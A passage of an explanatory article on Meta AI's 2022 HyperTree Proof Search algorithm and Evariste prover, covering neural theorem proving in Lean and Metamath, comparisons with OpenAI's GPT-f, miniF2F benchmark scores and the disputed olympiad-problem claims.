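# HyperTree Proof Search: Meta AI's 2022 theorem prover

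## Machine-checked proofs and neural provers up to early 2022

HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) is an algorithm that searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Researchers at Meta AI published it in May 2022 along with Evariste, a prover that uses HTPS and learns from its own searches while they run. Both are examples of neural theorem proving, in which a neural network suggests proof steps and a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Metamath, verifies each one. At the time, OpenAI held the best results in both Lean and Metamath, and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero was the obvious example of what search combined with learning could achieve.

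### Goals, tactics and proof assistants

Mathematicians mostly check proofs by reading them, and they can miss errors. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022), the paper that introduced HTPS, mentions a nineteenth-century proof of the four colour conjecture that turned out to be wrong. A proof assistant catches such errors, but writing a formal proof can take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

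In Lean, a user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, and then applies tactics to it. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with subgoals, and proving all the subgoals proves the goal. Each tactic is a program that writes part of a long, low-level proof, and a small, trusted program called the kernel checks the result. A language model can therefore suggest wrong tactics without making Lean accept a false theorem.

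Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Suppose n ≤ m, and the goal is n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` leaves two subgoals:

- the case k = 0, which is n + 0 ≤ m + 0;
- the induction step, which assumes n + k ≤ m + k and asks for n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1).

The case k = 0 is the original assumption, so the tactic `exact` closes it. For the induction step, a rewriting tactic applies a library theorem (a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b) to remove the 1 from both sides. The remaining goal is the induction hypothesis, which `exact` also closes.

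Working back from the statement to known facts in this way is called backward proving. The finished proof forms a hypertree, a tree in which one step can lead from a goal to several subgoals at once. A prover can choose any tactic for a goal, but that tactic proves the goal only if every resulting subgoal is proved.

Lean has some powerful tactics, such as `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, `norm_num`, which does numerical calculation, and `linarith`, which finds contradictions among linear inequalities. Metamath has no such tactics, and its only rule is substitution. Each proof step applies a theorem from the library by replacing its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same replacements, become the subgoals.

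*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) works through a Metamath proof of 3 + 2 = 5. The natural first step is to apply transitivity, which says that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the conclusion to the goal sets A to 3 + 2 and C to 5 but doesn't determine B. The library's proof uses 4 + 1 for B, which leaves 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 to prove, along with 4 + 1 = 5, the definition of 5. No mechanical procedure readily produces the 4 + 1, but a language model can generate it as text, and this was much of the appeal of language models. Metamath's drawback is that its proofs are long. In the paper's synthetic exercises, adding nine-digit numbers took 48 steps on average and dividing them took 93, where a system like Lean generally needs one tactic.

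### GPT-f and its queue

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, was a language model of the same family as GPT-3. They pre-trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then trained it on goals from Metamath's library, each paired with the next step in the library's proof.

To prove a new theorem, GPT-f runs a best-first search. It keeps a queue of open goals that initially holds only the theorem. Each expansion takes the goal at the head of the queue, samples 32 candidate steps from the model, discards those that Metamath rejects, and adds the subgoals of the rest to the queue. The standard limit is 128 expansions.

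Everything then depends on the order of the queue. In the basic version, a goal's priority is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to it:

priority(g) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)

The search expands goals in order of the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to them, highest first. Suppose the model proposes step A for the theorem with probability 0.5 and step B with probability 0.2. The subgoals of A each score 0.5, so the search expands them before those of B. If the best next step for each of them has probability 0.3, the resulting subgoals score at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. This is below 0.2, so the search sets A aside for now and expands the subgoals of B.

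Every extra step lowers the score, so the search tends to spread out before it goes deep. Lample and colleagues later pointed out that nothing keeps such a queue from jumping between rival partial proofs. Another weakness is that the score reflects how plausible the path to a goal was, not whether the goal can be proved.

Polu and Sutskever addressed that with a learned value function. They recorded which goals earlier searches had proved and trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a new goal. A goal's value was its own predicted probability multiplied by those of the other subgoals of the same step. Two rounds of searching and retraining raised the share of validation theorems proved from 42.6% to 47.2%; retraining on the new proofs without the value function reached only 43.2%. With a larger budget, the final system proved 56.2% of held-out Metamath theorems, against 21.2%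 for the previous best prover. Metamath's maintainers also accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) brought the approach to Lean in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*. Human-written tactic proofs were scarce, so they extracted additional training tasks, such as predicting the next lemma, from Lean's low-level proofs. Training on these tasks as well raised the success rate on held-out library theorems from 32% to 48%.

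### miniF2F and two ways of counting

Library theorems are awkward for comparing provers across proof assistants, because each assistant has its own library and many lemmas are internal details with no counterpart elsewhere. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) offered a common benchmark of 488 formalized problems, split equally into validation and test sets. Each set contains 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 60 from the American competitions AMC and AIME, 130 from MATH (a collection of exercises graded by difficulty), and 34 further exercises at school or undergraduate level. Most of the problems are in algebra, number theory and inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in most proof assistants.

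Formalizing a problem can also make it easier. When competitors have to find an answer, the miniF2F statement usually includes it, and the prover only has to prove that it is right. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) later found 16 unprovable statements, and discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half of the problems. The paper corrected statements in Lean 4, while the 2022 provers used an earlier version of Lean, so the counts may not carry over exactly. Still, miniF2F scores from that period measure performance on formal versions of competition problems, some of which are much easier than the originals.

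The first results showed how much the tactics mattered. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-f proved 29.2% of the test half in Lean and 1.6% in Metamath, after comparable amounts of training. One Lean proof shows why. The problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1, given a² + b² = 2. GPT-f called `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, and gave it the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The bound follows from the last fact, since expanding it gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. The tactic fails without such hints, and the problem doesn't include them, so the model had to generate them.

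Scores in this field include pass@k, the share of statements that a prover proves in at least one of k attempts. If a prover makes two attempts at each of four statements and succeeds twice on the first, once on the second and never on the other two, its pass@2 is 2/4, or 50%. Its pass@1, averaged over the attempts, is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The cumulative pass rate is the share of statements proved at least once during training that included those statements. If the same prover now trains on the four statements and proves the third one once, its cumulative pass rate is 75%, even if the final model never proves that statement again. The rate can only rise, and it may rest on hundreds of attempts. It should not be ranked alongside pass@k on unseen statements, because it measures how many statements were proved over the whole training process, while pass@k measures how well the prover handles new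 problems.

### Why not simply copy AlphaZero?

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, given only the rules. For any position, its single network outputs a probability for each move (the policy, **p**) and an estimate of the final result (the value, v).

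A tree search then improves on both. Each pass walks down from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree the network evaluates a new position, and that estimate feeds into the average for every move on the path. After many passes, the visit counts give a better guide to the right move than the raw policy did. AlphaZero plays against itself using those counts, written as probabilities **π**, and training adjusts the network to reduce

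(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. So the value moves towards what happened and the policy towards what the search preferred. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this kind of loop expert iteration: slow search finds good moves, a fast network learns to imitate them, and the better network makes the next search stronger.

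Theorem proving looks like a natural candidate for self-play, since a proof, like a game, has a clear-cut result. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) saw two obstacles to applying the method directly. First, the set of possible steps is infinite. A chess program can score every legal move, but a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, such as the number that satisfies a "there exists" claim. Second, a prover has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. A prover faces a fixed set of statements, and when one is too hard, nothing supplies an easier one to practise on.

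### OpenAI's curriculum, February 2022

GPT-f already handled the infinite set of steps by sampling them from a language model. Polu and colleagues made up for the missing opponent with a curriculum, a large set of statements of varied difficulty supplied without proofs.

"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" used a 774-million-parameter model in Lean, with 512 expansions per search and 8 sampled tactics per expansion. A new estimate of proof size determined which goals the search expanded first. The model assigns each goal probabilities across eleven buckets: 0 for no proof found, 1 for proofs of more than 20 steps, and so on up to 10 for the shortest proofs. The goal's value is the average bucket number, weighted by these probabilities and scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a goal with even odds of falling in bucket 0 or bucket 10 gets 0.5. This steers the search towards short proofs,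 though the gain over the older yes-or-no prediction was under one percentage point in most of the paper's comparisons.

In each round of expert iteration, the prover attempted every statement. The researchers then added the new proofs to the training data, along with goals that the searches had visited but failed to prove, and retrained the model. The statements were about 25,000 theorems from Lean's library, 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, and 327 exercises that the team had formalized by hand, mostly from problem-solving textbooks.

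The inequalities give the clearest evidence that this works. On the hardest of seven levels, which had 800 statements, the retrained prover found six proofs, while repeated searching without retraining found none. But 227 of the 327 textbook exercises remained unproved at the end, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that their set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

Results on the test half of miniF2F were as follows.

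| Prover (all in Lean) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, 2021 | 24.6% | 29.2% | – |
| Before the rounds of expert iteration | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After expert iteration on library theorems | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After expert iteration on the full curriculum | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

With 64 attempts per problem, the whole procedure added three percentage points, or about seven problems out of 244. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), the post that announced the work, gave a headline score of 41.2%, up from 29.3%. Those are pass@8 scores on the validation half; on the test half, the score rose from 29.2% to 34.5%.

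In early 2022 the best prover on this benchmark solved a little over a third of the test problems with 64 tries at each. It had proved two statements adapted from the IMO, one far weaker than the original problem. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100, then a leading AI chip. Polu and colleagues thought its main limitation was that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and OpenAI described it as "still very far from best-student performance". The search still worked through a queue one entry at a time, and the model was updated only after each round of some 33,000 proof attempts. Meta's researchers changed both in May.

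## May 2022: how the search works and how the prover learns

HTPS replaces GPT-f's queue with a graph of everything the search has tried so far. Two networks guide the search. The policy model proposes tactics for a goal, and the critic model estimates how likely the search is to prove that goal. The search repeats three steps (selection, expansion and back-propagation) until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

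### The three steps

The map begins with a single goal, the theorem. It grows into a hypergraph, which, unlike a hypertree, can contain loops. Several tactics can lead to the same goal. A proof is a hypertree within this map, running from the theorem down to tactics that leave nothing to prove.

In the selection step, HTPS starts at the theorem and picks the most promising tactic. It then follows all of that tactic's subgoals at once, picks the most promising tactic for each, and continues until every branch ends in a goal that is either solved or still unexplored. Each pass yields a partial proof, and proving its unexplored goals would prove the theorem. If a tactic leads back to a goal higher up in the same partial proof, HTPS deletes that tactic and starts the selection again, which can occasionally make it miss a valid proof.

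During expansion, the policy model samples tactics for each of the unexplored goals, the proof assistant runs them, and the search adds the valid tactics and their subgoals to the map. If several tactics leave the same subgoals, the search keeps only one (in Lean, the fastest). A goal is solved once one of its tactics leaves no subgoals, or only solved ones. It is invalid if the proof assistant rejects every sampled tactic, or if every valid tactic leads to an invalid goal. The search drops invalid goals and any tactic that depends on them, though such a goal may still be provable with a tactic the model didn't sample.

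Back-propagation then updates the search's estimates. Each goal at the edge of the partial proof gets a value v: 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and otherwise the critic model's estimate. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of the subgoals g₁, …, gₖ that its selected tactic leaves:

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₖ)

For every goal g and selected tactic t in the partial proof, the search keeps two running totals. N(g, t) counts how often it has selected t at g, and W(g, t) adds up the values v(g) from those passes. Their ratio is the tactic's average value:

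Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t)

On the next pass, the search uses these averages to choose again. In Lean and Metamath it follows PUCT, the rule from AlphaZero, and picks the tactic with the highest score:

Q(g, t) + c × P(t | g) × √(total visits to g's tactics) / (1 + N(g, t))

P(t | g) is the probability the policy model gives the tactic, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to past results. An unvisited tactic gets a Q of 0.5. Lample and colleagues also tried a variant that chooses tactics from a regularized version of the policy, but it did better than PUCT in only one of their three settings.

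### A worked example

The paper illustrates a single pass with a theorem g that has three possible tactics, t₀, t₁ and t₂. Selection picks t₁, which leaves the subgoals g₀ and g₁. The tactic selected for g₀ leaves g₂ and g₃, and the one for g₁ leaves g₄. Expansion finds a tactic that closes g₂, so its value is 1. The critic model gives 0.1 to g₃ and 0.4 to g₄. Working upwards:

- v(g₀) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
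- v(g₁) = 0.4
- v(g) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

This pass raises t₁'s N from 1 to 2 and its W from 0.5 to 0.54, so its Q falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

The paper's example doesn't include policy probabilities or an exploration constant. With illustrative values of c = 1 and policy probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the three tactics, the scores change as follows.

| Tactic | P (assumed) | N | Q | PUCT score before | PUCT score after |
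|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| t₁ | 0.6 | 1, then 2 | 0.50, then 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| t₂ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The new score for t₁, for example, is 0.27 + 0.6 × √3 / 3 ≈ 0.62. After this one poor result, the search turns to t₂ next, even though the policy model assigns t₁ three times the probability. The scores of t₀ and t₂ rise slightly, only because the total number of visits has grown.

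HTPS makes several selections before each round of expansion so that the networks can process many goals together. To keep these selections from all picking the same partial proof, HTPS immediately counts each selected tactic as visited, without adding anything to W. This lowers the tactic's score until its real value arrives, and steers the next selection elsewhere.

### Why follow every subgoal?

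HTPS expands a set of goals that would together complete a proof, whereas GPT-f's best-first search expands one goal at a time. A partial proof's value depends on the goals that remain, regardless of how many steps came before. HTPS also revises its estimates during the search. *HunyuanProver* (2024), which describes a later Lean prover, notes that a best-first search guided only by a critic inherits any bias in that critic, whereas a tree search can return to a goal and adjust the effort spent on it.

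AlphaZero is a closer comparison, but a game-playing search follows a single path, one move at a time. A prover can imitate this by treating the choice of subgoal as the move of an opponent who picks the hardest one, as the earlier prover Holophrasm did. But a subgoal that looks easy may be impossible to prove. A search that follows one subgoal at a time can neglect it and spend its effort on the others, which is wasted if that subgoal can't be proved.

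Following every possible reply is impractical in chess because the number of positions grows too quickly. It is practical in theorem proving because, although a goal may have dozens of candidate tactics, most tactics leave only one or two subgoals. Wasted effort is also a bigger problem for a prover, where "a dead end is just a dead end", as Meta AI's announcement of the system, *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022), puts it. A chess player may still win after a weak move, but a bad tactic often leaves a subgoal that nobody can prove.

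The product rule treats values as probabilities and assumes that they are independent, which Lample and colleagues did "for simplicity". This can undervalue a tactic whose subgoals are related. Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals and the critic gives each a value of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If both need the same trick, so that the prover finds either both proofs or neither, the real chance of proving both is 0.5.

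In Lean, subgoals can also depend on each other directly by sharing a metavariable, a hole in the proof that a later step has to fill. Filling it to suit one goal can make another unprovable, so HTPS keeps such goals together and separates only those that share no metavariable. According to *LeanTree* (2025), separating goals lets the search reuse them and work on them in parallel, and it gives the policy and critic models simpler inputs.

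*Nazrin* (2026), a paper on proof automation in Lean, credits HTPS with pioneering the use of products to value several goals together. GPT-f had already multiplied the values of subgoals from the same step, and HTPS extended this by carrying the product up through a whole partial proof. The open Lean prover in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how many steps remain and scores a set of subgoals by the hardest one still open, so two equally hard subgoals score no worse than one. Lample and colleagues didn't test their product against an alternative.

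### The model and its starting point

Evariste uses the same 600-million-parameter transformer as both its policy and critic models. A 12-layer encoder processes the goal, and a 6-layer decoder generates the tactic. Most of the capacity is in the encoder, so sampling many tactics for one goal takes fairly little compute. When the transformer acts as the critic, its output is limited to two tokens, one for provable and one for unprovable, and the probability of the provable token is the goal's estimated value.

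The team first trained the network to fill in hidden stretches of text from mathematics papers on arXiv, about 6 billion tokens. Adding code or general web pages made this pretraining less useful. They then trained the policy model on existing proofs, because a randomly initialized network would never produce a valid tactic and the search would have nothing to learn from. Metamath's library supplied about a million pairs of goals and tactics, and Lean's only 144,000. The critic learned only from searches.

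For Lean, the team added the extra tasks of Han and colleagues and computer-generated theorems. Without the generated theorems, the cumulative pass rate on the validation half of miniF2F fell from 58.6% to 54.9%, and pass@64 on the test half fell from 41.0% to 38.5%.

### Equations

Those theorems came from Equations, an environment the team built because Lean experiments were expensive and Metamath proofs were hard to read. In Equations, a prover applies simple rules, such as A + B = B + A, to prove equalities and inequalities. Equations has no equivalent of Lean's `ring` tactic, so even proving (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps in the paper's example.

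No library of human proofs exists for Equations, so a program generates training theorems. It starts from random expressions or assumptions and applies random rules to them, recording each step, so every theorem comes with a proof. The main test uses a separate set of 160 textbook-style identities without proofs, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh³(x) − 3 cosh(x).

The model soon proved all the generated theorems, but without further training it never proved more than 36% of the identities. After online training on the identities themselves, its cumulative pass rate was 91.3%. Repetition alone can't explain the gap, because the model without this training had a similar number of attempts. The 91.3% figure doesn't measure performance on new identities.

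Some of the proofs were very long. The rules give the sine and cosine of 0 and π/2 but not of π or 2π, so proving sin(2π + x) = sin(x) takes many steps. Evariste first proved it in 353 steps and later found a proof with 69.

### Training while searching

Evariste searches and retrains at the same time, whereas OpenAI's expert iteration alternated between the two. A controller hands out statements to provers, which run HTPS and send training examples to separate machines called trainers. The provers load the latest version of the model every five minutes. The main Lean runs used 200 provers, each with 48 processor cores, and 32 trainers.

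New examples replace the oldest ones in two fixed-size stores, one for the policy and one for the critic. The trainers draw on both stores and keep using the original human or generated proofs.

To test the five-minute interval, the team also tried updating the model every hour and every six hours on Equations. More frequent updates gave faster progress and a higher final pass rate. On Metamath, they compared five-minute updates only with no updates. The model without updates levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while the updated one passed 74% after seven days. The evidence that online training beats slower rounds of retraining therefore comes only from Equations.

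This and most of the paper's other ablations, which change one component at a time, used 16 trainers and 32 provers, so their scores are lower than the main results. Each figure comes from one training run and one evaluation, because repeating them would have cost too much. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

#### Which proofs to learn from

Lample and colleagues first tried AlphaZero's approach of training on the tactics the search favoured at every frequently visited goal, whether or not those tactics led to a proof. They compared this with training only on tactics from finished proofs. A search can find several proofs of the same theorem, so they also tried keeping only the minimal one, which in these two settings is the proof with the fewest steps.

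| Examples for the policy model | Metamath validation (pass@8) | Metamath test (pass@8) | Equations identities (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics the search favoured, as in AlphaZero | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Minimal proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of any solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Minimal proofs of any solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

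Training on minimal proofs worked best in every comparison. It beat training on AlphaZero-style examples by 17 points on the Metamath validation theorems but only 3 on the test theorems. Online training included the validation statements, so much of the larger gap may reflect how well the model learned those particular theorems. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) found that the shortest proof also tends to work best when plCoP, a different kind of prover, trains on one proof per theorem.

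In Lean, "shortest" is less clear, because one call to a powerful tactic can hide a lot of computation. The team tried minimizing the proof's depth and then the processor time it used. After three days, minimizing time gave a cumulative pass rate of 50.4% on miniF2F's validation half, against 47.5% for depth. It also cut the share of tactics that timed out by 40%. The prover relied less on `simp`, a slow general-purpose simplifier, and used rewriting with named theorems about three times as much.

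#### What the critic should predict

The critic's training target is 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid goals. Most goals in a search are neither. GPT-f's value function counted these as failures and gave them a target of 0. Evariste's critic instead uses the final Q of the best tactic at each such goal as the target, if the search has visited the goal often enough.

On Equations, the cumulative pass rate was 78.1% with these softer targets, 63.1% with GPT-f's harder ones, and 65.6% with no critic, so using a critic trained on the harder targets was worse than using none. On the Metamath test theorems, both kinds of target gave 57.4%, and the version with no critic gave 52.2%. Without a critic, the search still prioritized partial proofs with fewer open goals, because each open goal had a value of 0.5 and a partial proof with k open goals was therefore worth 0.5ᵏ.

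Wang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in 2026. Their prover solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with its value estimates and 193 with every estimate fixed at zero. But they switched the estimates off only after training, whereas Lample and colleagues trained a version of Evariste without a critic. A critic may matter more for finding proofs to learn from than for the final search.

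#### Random search settings

HTPS has many settings, and the best ones depend on the theorem. A long proof calls for depth and few tactics per goal, while a short proof with an unusual step calls for many tactics. The controller therefore draws the settings at random for each attempt:

- 8, 16, 32 or 48 sampled tactics per goal
- a limit of 1,000 to 10,000 expansions
- an exploration constant c between 0.01 and 100
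- a depth penalty that is sometimes switched off
- the randomness of the sampling, and a penalty on long tactics

Random settings modestly raised the Equations score from 73.8% to 78.1% and the Metamath test score from 56.2% to 57.4%, but fixed settings did slightly better on Metamath validation (69.8% against 68.6%).

### How much did the search itself contribute?

None of these experiments answers this question. The direct test would be to run the same trained model with the same budget under best-first search, but the paper reports no such run. Removing the critic measures only the critic's contribution, because HTPS still follows every subgoal and revises its averages without it.

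The closest thing to a direct comparison is on Metamath. With HTPS but no online training, the model proved 65.4% of validation theorems in 32 attempts, while GPT-f had reached 56.5% after expert iteration. The May version of the paper described this as "showing the benefits of HTPS". But the two provers also differed in their networks and pretraining, and HTPS could make 10,000 expansions per attempt, while GPT-f's standard limit was 128.

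The theorems were different too. Jason Rute, a co-author of the work by Han and colleagues, noted in his thread *Paper* (2022) on the Lean community's chat server that Meta's team had tested only on theorems that no other proof in the library uses. He suggested that many of these might be easy because they just combine lemmas already in the library. One of the Meta authors replied that early experiments had shown no difference between this selection and a random one, though the team hadn't checked again at the end. The NeurIPS version of the paper, from later that year, repeats the scores and leaves out the phrase about the benefits of HTPS, but its abstract still attributes the 65.4% to "HTPS alone".

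## 2022: benchmark scores and olympiad problems

On the test half of miniF2F, Evariste proved about 100 of the 244 problems in Lean, compared with 89 for OpenAI's February 2022 prover, which Meta's researchers also call GPT-f. Both had 64 attempts at each problem, and neither had trained on the test problems. Meta also published more striking results, including scores of 58.6% and later 67% on the validation half and proofs of ten olympiad problems, but these are harder to compare with earlier work.

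### Scores in Lean

Lample and colleagues began with a supervised model, which had learned only from existing proofs, and gave it new statements without proofs to attempt during online training. One run used the 327 textbook exercises from OpenAI's curriculum, and the team tested the model after one day and after seven. Another run used the validation half of miniF2F.

In the table, an asterisk marks a cumulative pass rate on statements that the prover trained on. The other scores are pass@64.

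| | Supervised model | GPT-f | Evariste, 1 day | Evariste, 7 days | Evariste, validation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training statements | none | exercises | exercises | exercises | miniF2F validation |
| miniF2F test | 35.3% | 36.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 41.0% |
| miniF2F validation | 38.5% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 47.5% | 58.6%* |
| The 327 exercises | 20.8% | 30.6%* | 33.6%* | 42.5%* | 32.1% |
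| Training cost (A100-days) | 50 | 2,000 | 230 | 1,620 | 1,360 |

Part of Evariste's lead on the test half predated its online training. Its supervised model scored 35.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-f scored 33.6% before expert iteration. Evariste then gained 5.3 points from seven days of training on the exercises, and GPT-f gained 3.0 from expert iteration.

On the validation half, the two provers were only about one problem apart after training on the same exercises. Over all 488 problems, Evariste was about ten ahead. The team ran each evaluation once and reported no error bars, so it is unclear how much of that lead would remain in a second run.

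Each of Evariste's attempts in these tests was also a larger search, with up to 5,000 expansions compared with 512 for OpenAI's. Kaiyu Yang pointed out in Rute's thread about the paper that Evariste's random search settings applied here too, so its 64 attempts were more varied than 64 repeats of one search.

The 58.6% corresponds to 143 validation problems that Evariste proved at least once while training on them. Training on a set of statements mostly helped with that same set. The validation run did 11 points better than the seven-day run on the validation problems but 10 points worse on the exercises. Such training can still be useful, and Rute gave the example of someone who has split a large proof into lemmas and leaves the prover to work on them for days.

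The improvement "from 31% to 42%" in the paper's abstract also refers to training statements. GPT-f had proved 100 of the 327 exercises by the end of its training, and Evariste proved 139. The paper doesn't label GPT-f's 30.6% as cumulative, and Rute asked why in 2023, but the figure matches the cumulative count of 100 out of 327.

The strongest evidence for Evariste's efficiency is that it passed GPT-f on the test half after one day, using 230 A100-days of computation, about a ninth of what GPT-f's training used. By then it had attempted each exercise 250 times on average. The 230 A100-days count only graphics processors, not the 9,600 ordinary processor cores that Evariste used to run Lean.

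### Scores in Metamath

For Metamath, the team trained the model on statements drawn equally from the library's training and validation sets, using 128 trainers and 256 provers. The team did not use the test theorems in training.

| | Validation, pass@8 | Validation, pass@32 | Test, pass@8 | Test, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| Evariste | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

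Evariste's cumulative rate on the validation theorems was 82.6%. GPT-f had reached 56.5% on its validation set and 56.2% on its test set.

Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32 added only 0.2 points to the validation score, because Evariste had already learned to prove most of the validation theorems within its reach. The same increase added 6.8 points to the test score. The test score of 72.4% is therefore the better guide to performance on new theorems, and it is 11 points above the supervised model's score.

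Meta tested its prover on theorems that no other proof in the library uses, while OpenAI chose GPT-f's test theorems at random. Rute objected that Meta's theorems might be easier, which would affect the comparison. Rute also noted that they might be harder, since many could be recent additions that nobody has built on yet, or fairer, since a prover can't train on proofs that use a test theorem.

Guillaume Lample replied for Meta's team, citing the early experiments that had shown no difference. He added that the team had kept duplicates out of the training set, since Metamath's library often keeps an old proof of a theorem under a second name. If the early results still held for the final model, the choice of theorems explains little of the 16-point gap on the test sets. Stanislas Polu, who led the work on GPT-f, called the objection fair but thought the Lean scores were what mattered. He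 suggested running both provers on the Metamath version of miniF2F, which the paper hadn't done.

### Which ten olympiad problems?

On 3 November 2022, Meta AI announced that its prover had solved ten problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), "5x more than any previous AI system". The comparison was probably with OpenAI's prover, which had solved two problems adapted from the IMO.

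Meta also announced a score of 67% on miniF2F's validation half, or about 163 problems, and called this 20 percent better than the published state of the art. That matches the difference in percentage points from GPT-f's 47.3%. But GPT-f wasn't trained on the validation statements, while Evariste was trained on them for its 58.6% in May. In the announcement, Meta didn't specify whether the 67% was cumulative or how many attempts it took, and gave no test score.

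In *Meta IMO result*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Sid (2022) asked whether the improvement came from more computing power or a new technique. Nobody there explained the improvement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that when he questioned the team at a conference in Paris, they told him that "10 IMO problems" didn't mean ten problems that had appeared at an IMO, and they couldn't tell him which ten they were.

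Sid had assumed they were among the miniF2F problems labelled as IMO problems. This would fit Buzzard's account, because the labels are unreliable. Joseph Myers, another participant, pointed out that the problem named `imo_2007_p6` is really A6 on that year's shortlist, the list of candidate problems for the IMO.

Meta also described the ten problems as "unseen". This could mean that Evariste had never trained on them, or only that it had not been given their proofs. Neither the announcement nor the paper defines the word or lists the ten problems.

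### Three proofs

The paper and the announcement show three proofs of problems labelled "IMO". One proves a genuine olympiad question, one proves something easier than the original, and one depends on a mistake in the formal statement.

#### IMO 1964, problem 1(b)

The task is to prove that 7 never divides 2ⁿ + 1. The powers 2, 4, 8, 16, … leave remainders 2, 4, 1, 2, … when divided by 7, and the pattern repeats because multiplying by 8 doesn't change the remainder. Adding 1 to the remainder gives 3, 5 or 2, none of which is a multiple of 7.

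Evariste's proof in Lample and colleagues' paper uses the same cycle. In effect, it shows that if r is the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 7, then r + 1 is not 0 and is less than 7. The first part is immediate. The second rules out r = 6, the only remainder that would make 2ⁿ + 1 divisible by 7. The proof shows this by strong induction, assuming the result for all smaller exponents. The tactic `norm_num` handles the smallest exponents by calculation, and each larger one reduces to the exponent three below it.

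The formal statement accurately expresses part (b), which is easy by olympiad standards, but omits part (a), which asks when 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1.

#### IMO 1984, problem 2

Competitors had to find one pair of positive integers a and b such that 7 divides none of a, b and a + b, but 7⁷ divides (a + b)⁷ − a⁷ − b⁷. The usual solution starts by factorizing:

(a + b)⁷ − a⁷ − b⁷ = 7ab(a + b)(a² + ab + b²)²

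The leading 7 contributes one of the seven factors of 7, and ab(a + b) contributes none. The other six must come from (a² + ab + b²)², so a² + ab + b² must be a multiple of 7³ = 343. Setting it equal to 343 with b = 1 gives a² + a + 1 = 343, so a = 18 and the pair (18, 1) works.

The formal statement instead requires a proof that any such pair has a + b ≥ 19. The factorization also gives a short proof of this. Since a² + ab + b² is at least 343, and (a + b)² is larger still, (a + b)² must exceed 343. But 18² is 324, so a + b is at least 19.

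Evariste's proof in Meta AI's announcement doesn't use this idea. It assumes that a + b is at most 18, which leaves 153 pairs of positive integers, and checks by cases that none of them works. Meta AI acknowledged that the problem might be one of the most approachable at the IMO, but considered it hard for a prover because proofs in Lean's library rarely check every case.

Buzzard objected in Sid's thread that the proof never shows that a sum of 19 is possible. The hard part for competitors was finding a pair that shows this, but the formal statement omits that task and reveals the number 19.

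#### IMO 2001, problem 6

This problem takes positive integers a > b > c > d that satisfy

ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c)

and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. One example is a = 21, b = 18, c = 14 and d = 1. Both sides of the equation are then 312, and ab + cd = 392.

The formal version declared the variables as natural numbers, and in Lean natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so 19 − 21 is 0. Lample and colleagues explain that Lean therefore evaluates the last bracket as max(b + d − a, 0) + c. In the example, the bracket becomes 14 instead of 12, so the equation no longer holds.

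In fact it never holds. Writing m for max(b + d − a, 0), the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

m(b + d + a − c) + (b − c)(c − d)

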